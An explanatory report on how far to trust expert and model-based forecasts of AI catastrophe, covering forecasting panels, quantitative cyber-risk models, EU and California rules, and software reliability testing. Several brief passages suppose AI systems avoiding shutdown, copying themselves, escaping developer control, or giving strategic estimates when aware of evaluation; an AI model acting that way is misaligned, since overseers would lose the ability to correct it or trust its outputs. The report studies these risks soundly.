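The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has found a different compromise. Its 2013 report concentrated on a "likely" range for sea-level rise. Willy Aspinall, one of the ice-sheet researchers, told the University of Bristol that this could mislead decision-makers about the true risks. The IPCC's 2021 report used the 2019 elicitation, but only in a separate set of projections that included processes in which the IPCC had low confidence. With very high emissions, that set gives a 17% chance of more than 1.61 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, according to figures in *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene*. An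 engineer designing a flood barrier can plan for that figure, while people with much less at stake can reasonably ignore it.

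## What experts and forecasters say about AI catastrophe, and how far to trust it

Public figures give very different probabilities that AI will destroy humanity, often called p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and about 20% from Elon Musk, while Yann LeCun, who helped to invent modern AI, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another of its inventors, says 10% to 20%, but adds that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

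Researchers have tried to improve on the celebrities' guesses by asking large panels the same precisely worded questions. The panels' answers are better documented, but nobody can yet check the most important ones.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. It recruited 89 experts on AI and other threats, and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions in areas such as politics. Participants answered alone, then argued in teams, and could win money for persuasive explanations. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so on distant questions the institute rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

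The table gives the median probability that AI causes human extinction.

| By | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

Members of each group disagreed with each other even more than the two groups did. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold difference. Among the superforecasters' nonzero estimates, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

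By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other AI tests, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

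The four results are modest evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better than the superforecasters did, but they are not direct evidence about whether AI is dangerous. If the four tests were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities would make the results about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But faster progress in AI would raise all the scores together, so the tests are not independent. Treating the results as a single surprise reduces the factor to about 2.5.

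Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts had been too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended past trends. The institute also found no significant link between people's accuracy and their long-term fears. An official would therefore have learned almost nothing about the risk of extinction by trusting whoever had the better record.

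### Looking for a question that would change minds

In 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, took part for eight weeks. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimate was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

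The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they identified was independent testers finding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about 1 point. Much of the disagreement came from broader beliefs, such as how quickly the world can change and how well societies respond to threats.

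The worried group and the sceptics agreed much more about the distant future. The worried group put the chance of AI severely harming humanity within a thousand years, including harm short of extinction, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Many of the sceptics therefore doubted that disaster would come soon or be total more than they doubted that AI was dangerous.

### A panel that answers every month

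*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute questions them monthly, alongside superforecasters and members of the public, which shows how their views change. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and the superforecasters had raised their expectations more.

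In May and June 2026, the panel considered catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Experts gave separate answers for a future in which AI is still a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

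| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the probability of a catastrophe of this size by 2100 at about 2%, and AI experts put it at 12%. The 2026 estimates for slow and rapid progress therefore differ by about as much as the two groups did in 2022. Some of the earlier disagreement may have been about how fast AI would improve, and evidence since then has counted against the superforecasters' view on that question.

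The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. The superforecasters, who have the best forecasting records, were the most pessimistic on this question, so they do not dismiss every danger from AI.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

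The most alarming figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts conducted between September and November 2025. The experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of risk if companies and governments took no new precautions. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, affordable precautions, the experts still put the chance above 10% for five risks.

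Catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage in any of eight other areas, such as privacy and democracy. The first two thresholds are far apart. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13 million in 2023, so $100 billion corresponds to about 7,700 deaths. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage. A reader who takes "catastrophic" to mean a million deaths may be imagining something much worse than the experts were.

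The choice of experts probably raised the figures too. Some nominated themselves, and the researchers or their contacts invited 826 people, of whom only 163 completed the survey. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the people rating a danger were those who had chosen to study it. The number of raters ranged from 163 for AI systems that nobody can interpret to 34 for environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and note that their experts had no proven forecasting record. The survey also reports averages, which a few very worried people can raise, whereas LEAP reports medians.

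LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of the smaller disaster by 2050 and, if it happened, a 1-in-4 chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 16% chance by 2031. As a rough comparison, the Delphi experts gave 21.5% to dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. Other kinds of harm in the Delphi definition may explain some of the difference, and so may losses that build up over several years without any single event. Because the definition includes those other harms, 21.5% is not an estimate of the chance that AI kills a million people by 2030.

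The 24 figures also can't be added up. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

But the risks overlap heavily. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. "Competitive dynamics", or companies or countries racing one another, does harm mainly by making other failures more likely. If every catastrophe fell under several headings, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%, the largest single figure. The answers are therefore consistent with one another, but they allow a total anywhere from 21.5% to nearly 100%. Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask for the overall chance.

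They argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many official risk frameworks, and cite those for dams. That would be true if the catastrophe were a million deaths, but the case is much weaker if it were $100 billion in losses spread across the world economy, which some profitable technologies may already cause.

### How the question changes the answer

People are bad at expressing very small probabilities, and the form of the question can change their answers enormously. As part of the 2022 project, the institute asked 912 American college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave participants examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median answer was then 1 in 30 million.

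The second answer is 600,000 times smaller than the first. Whatever the true probability is, at least one of the answers is wrong by a factor of more than 700. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal blames anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers a question brings to mind. Percentages suggest numbers between 1 and 100, and the lightning example suggests one in hundreds of thousands. The follow-up changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. Experts who have thought about the subject for years may also be harder to sway than the public.

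False modesty can also inflate probability estimates. As titotal points out, someone who knows nothing about volcanoes may feel it's arrogant to put the chance of a Yellowstone super-eruption in the next 50 years below 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

The Delphi experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A person with no opinion who divided them evenly would give catastrophe 20%, and psychologists have found that people tend towards an even split. The experts rated some risks much lower than others, so they were not simply splitting the points evenly. But anyone using whole points could not give a chance between zero and 1%, so the method is unsuitable for measuring a chance of 1 in 10,000.

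A survey question's wording can also mislead the researchers. In 2025, LEAP asked its members what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the first version of the report described as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal shows why the two differ. Someone might think rapid progress is 23% likely, and expect 90% of the panel to report it if it happens and 20% to report it if it doesn't. That person should answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The institute corrected the text. It had asked the question this way so that it could score the answers later, but policymakers may want a different question answered.

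### The argument for ignoring the numbers

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against using such figures, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They start from the principle that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably be expected to accept. A forecaster could supply such reasons by pointing to similar past cases, a reliable theory or a proven record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available for human extinction from AI.

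**Past cases.** Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no suitable reference class, because the extinction of animals and the industrial revolution reveal nothing about whether people can control a superintelligent machine. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, treated humans as an earlier case of a newly dominant intelligent species and looked at measures such as how much of the Earth's land they have taken over. Depending on the measure, the estimates ranged from less than 1 in 10 billion to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean was about 6%, and their weighted geometric mean was about 0.014%, more than 400 times lower. With many candidate classes and no agreed way to choose among them, a government is in much the same position as if it had none.

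Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. No comparable theory covers the overall risk of extinction from AI, which depends on future inventions and on how governments react. This is less of a problem for particular steps that engineers can test, such as whether an AI system can break into a power company's network.

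A forecaster's good record on elections gives little reason to believe their prediction of an unprecedented event, such as an alien landing. Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring can hardly detect people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that under a common scoring rule it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher.

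That calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both scores alike, and about 140,000 forecasts are enough. Only the 1,400 or so about events with a true chance below 1% matter, because the two agree on everything else. A large forecasting organisation might be able to collect that many. But the number grows as the probabilities shrink, and detecting a forecaster who never goes below 1 in a million would take about 14 million questions about events rarer than that. The objection therefore holds for risks far below 1%, but it overstates the difficulty for risks near 1%.

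Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. They point out that people who fear AI are more likely to study it, which is a fair criticism of the Delphi panel. Their argument about the scoring rule is weaker. The rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so they think an unsure forecaster will report the high end of their range. But someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should say about 5%, the average of the two, which is close to the high end even without any bias.

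### What the replies establish

Defenders of forecasting reply that scoring shorter-term questions can show who understands AI better. The tournament scored such questions, and its results only partly support this reply. They revealed a serious error about the pace of AI, which mattered to many people's estimates of risk, but they did not show whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

A better reply is that a government that refuses to use a number still acts as if it had one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of disaster, p, satisfies:

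0.5 × p × $10 trillion > $10 billion, or p > 0.2%

Officials who reject the rule as too expensive are assuming that the chance is below 0.2%. They don't need a precise estimate, but they do need a reason to think the chance is below that figure. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar assumption when they advise governments not to restrict AI development and predict that restrictions would probably increase the risk.

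Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. This is a political view, and legal systems differ on it. The US Supreme Court placed the burden on the regulator in *Benzene*, but the European court in *Pfizer* let the EU act on a serious scientific assessment without proof of harm. In the calculation above, as in Judge Posner's formula for injunctions, a large enough disaster can justify almost any rule, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to warn governments against reasoning that way.

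A narrower version of their conclusion holds. Regulators restrict carcinogens using estimated risks of 1 in 100,000 that no experiment could confirm, and courts accept this because the agency publishes its animal data and method, which opponents can challenge. Opponents have much less to challenge in a median forecast of 3%. The tournament's forecasters wrote long explanations, but Narayanan and Kapoor found that these contained speculation about how AI might behave, unsupported by quantitative models. A government could not defend a costly ban by citing that median alone, but it might be able to defend one with an explicit chain of reasoning, even if the final probability remained uncertain.

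### What an institution can learn from the disagreement

Disagreement on this scale is not evidence that the risk is small. Suppose a regulator gives a 95% chance of being right to the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who put the risk at 0.12%, and a 5% chance to the worried group, who put it at 20%. The combined estimate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.12%, or about 1.1%, nine times the sceptics' figure. To stay near 0.12%, the regulator would have to be more than 99% sure that the worried group was wrong. However, any group could raise the result by announcing a bigger number, so the regulator has to base the 5% on the worried group's arguments and evidence, not on how confident the group is.

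A court would get little help from any of these panels. Even the 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050 is not tied to any particular defendant, and a judge who wanted an imminent threat, as the judges in Hamm did, would find 2050 too far away. An insurer would want to know how large the losses might be and how many customers would suffer them at once, but the panels did not estimate either.

The figures are more useful to a regulator because experts and superforecasters agree about the smaller disasters. Both groups in LEAP thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A regulator could rely on this agreement to require a water company to keep manual controls for any system it hands over to AI, without deciding which group is right about extinction.

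## How AI risk models turn scenarios into probabilities

A risk model splits a forecast into smaller estimates, such as how many criminals try a certain kind of attack and how often they succeed. Critics can challenge each estimate, whereas a panel's median forecast gives them little to check. Engineers break down risks the same way with fault trees, using rates they can measure, such as how often a pump fails. But nobody has measured most of the steps that might lead to an AI disaster.

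### From a scenario to an expected loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method developed at SaferAI, a nonprofit. It has six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, meaning a type of attacker, a target and a kind of attack.
2. Break it into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the loss from each success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage of the attack.
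3. Estimate each input for a world where attackers don't use AI.
4. For each input, pick a test of AI systems that bears on it, usually a benchmark (a standard set of tasks).
5. Ask experts how the input would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The increase in attackers' ability is called uplift.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times, multiply them, and collect the results into a distribution of expected annual losses.

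In an invented example, an attack has three stages. Without AI, attackers complete them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, so 2% of attempts succeed. With AI, the figures are 60%, 50% and 15%, so 4.5% succeed.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 4.5% |
| Loss per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $121.5 million |

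The largest change is in the chance of success, which slightly more than doubles. But the changes multiply, so the expected loss rises sixfold.

An outside expert reviews the estimates for the world without AI. To test one reviewer, the SaferAI team replaced three of the twelve probabilities with false ones, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but he was checking figures for attacks that already happen, and the estimates of uplift are much harder to check.

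### Nine models of cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. In seven of them, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected annual loss. The estimates were significantly higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in the study's two benchmarks. Depending on the scenario, AI mainly increased the number of attackers or made attacks more successful or more damaging. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions, and the AI systems behind them are now more than a year old.

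A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated the uplift for all nine scenarios, but human experts estimated it for only one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. In that scenario, the increase in total risk based on the experts' estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on the model's.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The language model's explanation was that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that part of the drop came from the shape of the model's ranges. The ranges for the world without AI were often lopsided, with a few extreme values that pulled up the average. The model tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average even when it predicted that AI would make little difference.

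### Why the average can far exceed the typical result

In the invented example, suppose that $121.5 million is the median, and that each of the four inputs has a 90% chance of lying between a third of its central value and three times that value. If the inputs are independent and follow log-normal curves, then

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the total's natural logarithm. Each input adds about 0.446 to σ², so the four add 1.78, and the mean is 2.44 times the median, or $297 million. Now widen the ranges for the number of groups, attempts and losses to ten times either way. The median stays the same, but the mean rises to $2.9 billion.

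In the human experts' estimates for ransomware, the mean was higher than the entire middle half of the simulated results, so at least three-quarters of the results were below it. Whoever has to pay for the losses needs the mean, but it depends heavily on extreme values, which experts find hardest to estimate.

The distribution is also easy to misread, because it describes uncertainty about the average annual loss, not how bad one year could be. Suppose a disaster has a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion. An expert who was sure of both numbers would put its average annual cost at exactly $1 billion, and a reader might wrongly conclude that a $100 billion loss in one year was impossible. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme losses separately.

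"Dissolving AI Risk", a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer using the name Froolow, was an early attempt to apply this kind of simulation to AI catastrophe. Froolow started from an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, then collected people's probabilities for each step and combined them at random. Most combinations gave a low risk and a few gave a very high one. Froolow gave a headline estimate of 1.6% and argued that we probably live in one of the low-risk worlds.

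The main objection is that a wide spread of possible risks does not make the overall risk small. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, and half the respondents put the probability of each step at 90% while half put it at 10%.

| Answers drawn | Share of combinations | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two of 90%, one of 10% | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One of 90%, two of 10% | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
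| 10%, 10%, 10% | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

Half the combinations give a risk below 1%. The geometric mean of the odds, the kind of average behind Froolow's headline figure, gives a risk of about 3%, while the arithmetic mean is 12.5%. The arithmetic mean is the figure to use when deciding what to spend on prevention, as it is when experts hold rival theories.

Another objection is that the essay mixed answers from different people. If half of the respondents say 90% every time and the other half say 10%, the first group believes the risk is 72.9% and the second believes it is 0.1%. The mean is then 36.5%, almost three times as high as when the answers are mixed. The essay was still right that it would be very valuable to find out whether one particular combination in the table is true, because that combination, one of eight, accounts for 73% of the total risk.

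SaferAI's simulations partly avoid the mixing problem by taking all the inputs for each draw from one expert, but they still treat each expert's uncertainties about different inputs as independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a system that helps with one stage of an attack probably helps with others. Modelling these links takes a lot of work, because ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be correlated.

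Leaving out scenarios also biases the total. The categories in Murray and colleagues' method allow 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack, but the team modelled only nine scenarios. Many workshop participants therefore thought of such totals as lower bounds. The true risk could still be lower, because the nine models also leave out the ways defenders might use AI. The method also works poorly for entirely new attacks. If amateurs never attempt a certain attack today, the estimated number of attempts without AI is zero, and multiplying it to account for AI still gives zero.

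### From a test score to a probability

The weakest step is inferring a criminal's chance of success from a benchmark score. SaferAI used the benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws of the kind that companies pay outsiders to find. A competition puzzle has a known solution and nobody defending it, while a criminal has to choose a victim, avoid the victim's security staff and get paid. According to Jackson and colleagues, benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists and don't measure how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow.

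The experts have to judge how an AI system's ability to solve puzzles would affect an attacker's chance of success at a stage of an attack. For example, they might estimate a criminal gang's chance of breaking into a company if the gang had an AI system that could solve a particular puzzle and all the easier ones. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post about the project, the SaferAI team reports that some experts thought the puzzle they were given had little to do with the stage they were assessing.

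One commenter on the post argued that it would be more accurate to show experts the AI system and ask them directly how much damage it would do. Experts could then allow for things the model leaves out, such as criminals rushing into a profitable kind of attack or companies spending more on defence. The team replied that a single total doesn't reveal where the risk comes from, and that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more. The commenter made the good point in reply that if experts agree on every input but not on the total, they must disagree about how the inputs combine, and that the team has hidden this disagreement by choosing the formula itself.

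Neither side has shown that its approach is more accurate for AI. The team hopes to try both and compare the totals, which is sensible because a large gap would mean that the formula was missing something or that the experts had not thought through the details.

A risk model can also start from a dangerous capability instead of a benchmark score. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research group GovAI, considers worms like NotPetya, which spread by themselves and destroy data. In a small pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and forecasters assumed that AI had enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the most important component. Under that assumption, their median probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their estimate of expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions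 of dollars. These figures are conditional, so a regulator would still need to know whether any AI system provides that capability, but testers can look for it directly, without interpreting a benchmark score.

Nobody can check a model's overall estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened. The workshop participants suggested checking parts of the estimate, for example by running trials in which some people attempt one stage of an attack with AI and others attempt it without AI.

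### Language models as stand-in experts

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate uplift, and nine accepted. Each had to estimate about ten inputs at five levels of AI capability, then revise the answers after a discussion. This can take up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario. The workshop participants also said that few people know enough about both AI and the relevant danger. Skilled general forecasters might partly make up for this shortage, but it is unclear whether their skill extends to such technical questions.

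The team therefore turned to a language model, Claude, and asked it for estimates with reasons from each of five invented personas, such as an experienced tester of companies' defences. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the loss per attack, were up to 70% lower. Errors of that size also multiply. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the loss per successful attempt are each 70% too low, the total loss is 97% too low.

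The five personas also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this may only be because one language model answered as all five. That model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the systems whose test scores defined the current level of AI in the study, which introduces a circularity. Jackson and colleagues worry that as AI systems become more capable and more aware of being evaluated, their estimates could become biased or even strategic. They recommend combining language models with human oversight. For now, the human estimates are not a reliable standard either. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was only a third of their figure for attacks without it, apparently because they ignored the starting estimate.

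### Pricing disasters that nobody has seen

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the biggest problem is that analysts have not imagined many of the possible disasters. It proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, including what causes them and what might limit the damage. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, would then estimate how often each catastrophe might happen and how much it would cost. Officials would combine the results, and the groups would repeat the process regularly.

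In the simplest version of the calculation, disasters arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each causes a loss Z:

expected annual loss = λ × average of Z

Suppose analysts know of one kind of AI disaster, with a rate of 1 in 50 a year and a loss of $5 billion, so the expected annual loss is $100 million. Scenario writers then describe another, which underwriters put at 1 in 1,000 a year with a loss of $500 billion. The annual chance of some disaster barely changes, from about 2% to 2.1%, but the expected loss rises to $600 million. Failing to imagine one rare scenario can therefore make the estimate of expected loss far too low, even if every other number is right.

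The proposal's main precedent comes from terrorism insurance. In 2024 the US government asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. It specified the amount of explosive, the time of day and the wind. But in the request that Carpenter and colleagues quote, the government asked only for losses, which insurers can estimate much more easily than how often such attacks will happen.

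Every detail added to a story makes it less probable, but often makes people find it more convincing. Keeping the underwriters separate from the writers should help with this. An underwriter would still have to judge which similar disasters to group with the story, because the chance of that exact bomb on that exact corner is close to zero. The proposal is therefore more promising as a way to find missing scenarios than as a source of reliable frequencies.

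### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories agree to model how each risk could lead to harm and to estimate the probability and severity of that harm, either numerically or qualitatively. They must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and they may define risk levels by what a model can do. The code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what those are.

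California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a numerical threshold for harm but not for its probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess these risks and what capability thresholds they use.

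So neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires a numerical probability. Two companies could disagree about whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe is "material". The words "single incident" also exclude much of what SaferAI's cybercrime models measure. A worm that caused $10 billion of damage might count as a catastrophic risk, but the attacks in the invented example would not, even if they cost $2.9 billion a year in total, because each successful attack costs $600,000.

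### Whether the law should set a number

Supporters of numerical thresholds point to aviation and nuclear power. US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers could model the risks of AI, independent experts could audit the models, and regulators could compare the results with limits set in advance. Touzet and colleagues also found that these two industries and three others have firm requirements that do not depend on probabilities, and they think AI needs both kinds of rule.

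A numerical threshold is also harder to reinterpret than one stated in words. The SaferAI team's post quotes an OpenAI threshold that depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A company under commercial pressure can persuade itself that the assistance is not quite meaningful. If the threshold is a number, the company has to change an assumption to bring its estimate below it, and an auditor can ask why the assumption changed.

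Current estimates are too uncertain for a pass-or-fail test. With a limit of $200 million a year, the scenario in the invented example would pass if the law used the median of $121.5 million and fail if it used the mean of $297 million. Replacing human experts with a language model could change the estimate tenfold. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough also needs an upper bound on its risk, but models that cover only some scenarios tend to give lower bounds. Aviation regulators can check their assumptions against a record that grows by tens of millions of flight hours a year, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

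Choosing the limit is hard even where past cases are plentiful. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, also from GovAI, discusses whether a 10% increase in cybercrime should be enough to require action. Estimates of the current total range from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to more than a trillion, so nobody could reliably detect a 10% increase.

For now, regulators would do better to require developers to publish numerical estimates, with their assumptions, than to ban any system whose estimate exceeds a limit. Critics could then challenge the inputs, as they can with an agency's cancer estimates. The models may also be good enough for choosing between precautions because, as Jackson and colleagues note, two models can disagree widely about the total damage but agree on which precaution would prevent the most.

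In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) suggest relying much less on probabilities. They point out that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out risks with an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, however severe, and emerging risks more than two years away. They suggest that governments instead collect a wide range of scenarios and ask what officials would need to be able to do in each, such as shut down the computers running an escaped AI system. Governments could then invest first in powers that would help in many scenarios.

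This avoids arguing over whether a disaster has a 1% or a 0.01% chance. But the pilot assessed just 13 of 65 government capabilities, with at most two ratings of each, so its rankings are only illustrative. It also gave every scenario equal weight, so a government that based its spending on the rankings would have to defend the assumption that the scenarios are equally likely, or at least equally important.

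## What AI tests and incidents can prove about rare failures

Developers can replace some of the guesses in a risk model with measurements by running an AI system through thousands of tests and studying past incidents. This works well for frequent errors, but rare failures are much harder to measure, as engineers found when computers began to fly aircraft.

### How much testing a rare failure needs

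Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that testing alone cannot demonstrate that software meets aviation's limit of one dangerous failure in a billion hours. Even ten thousand computers running in parallel would need 11 years to complete a billion hours. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the software meets the limit would require three times as long without a failure.

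Butler and Finelli found that predicting the failure rate from how quickly testers stop finding new faults also requires far too much testing. Some engineers had separate teams write the same program, so that the correct versions could outvote a faulty one. The calculated risk is tiny if the versions are assumed to fail independently, but nobody can confirm that assumption by experiment at such low failure rates.

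Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered what a clean record predicts. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and the analyst began with no idea of its failure rate. The chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is:

t / (t + s)

This is Laplace's rule adapted to continuous time. If s equals t, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure give only an even chance of another thousand.

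Regulators approve such software anyway. *Design for Validation* quotes a British aviation official who admitted that his agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. Regulators rely heavily on how carefully developers designed and checked the program. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure reliability in some cases, and that those who only follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk. His argument is reasonable for modest targets. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is often feasible.

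AI developers can run far more trials than aircraft makers. In a 2026 investigation, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models at work. But they cover several models and many kinds of task, so the number relevant to any one model doing one kind of task is much smaller.

### Letting other evidence count

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a credence for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify all of those. Littlewood, Strigini and others developed conservative Bayesian methods, in which experts commit to a single statement they can defend. The analyst considers every set of credences consistent with that statement and reports the worst result.

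Suppose experts have examined a program's design and give a probability θ that it contains no fault that could cause a certain failure. If it does contain one, it fails at some unknown rate λ. After t clean hours, the chance of another s clean hours is:

[θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λ(t + s))] / [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λt)]

The analyst uses whichever λ makes this smallest. The table gives the result when s equals t.

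| Experts' probability that there is no fault | Minimum chance of another clean period as long |
|---|---|
| 0 | No guarantee |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 97% |

Most of that 97% comes from the experts. Before any testing, the guarantee would already have been 90%.

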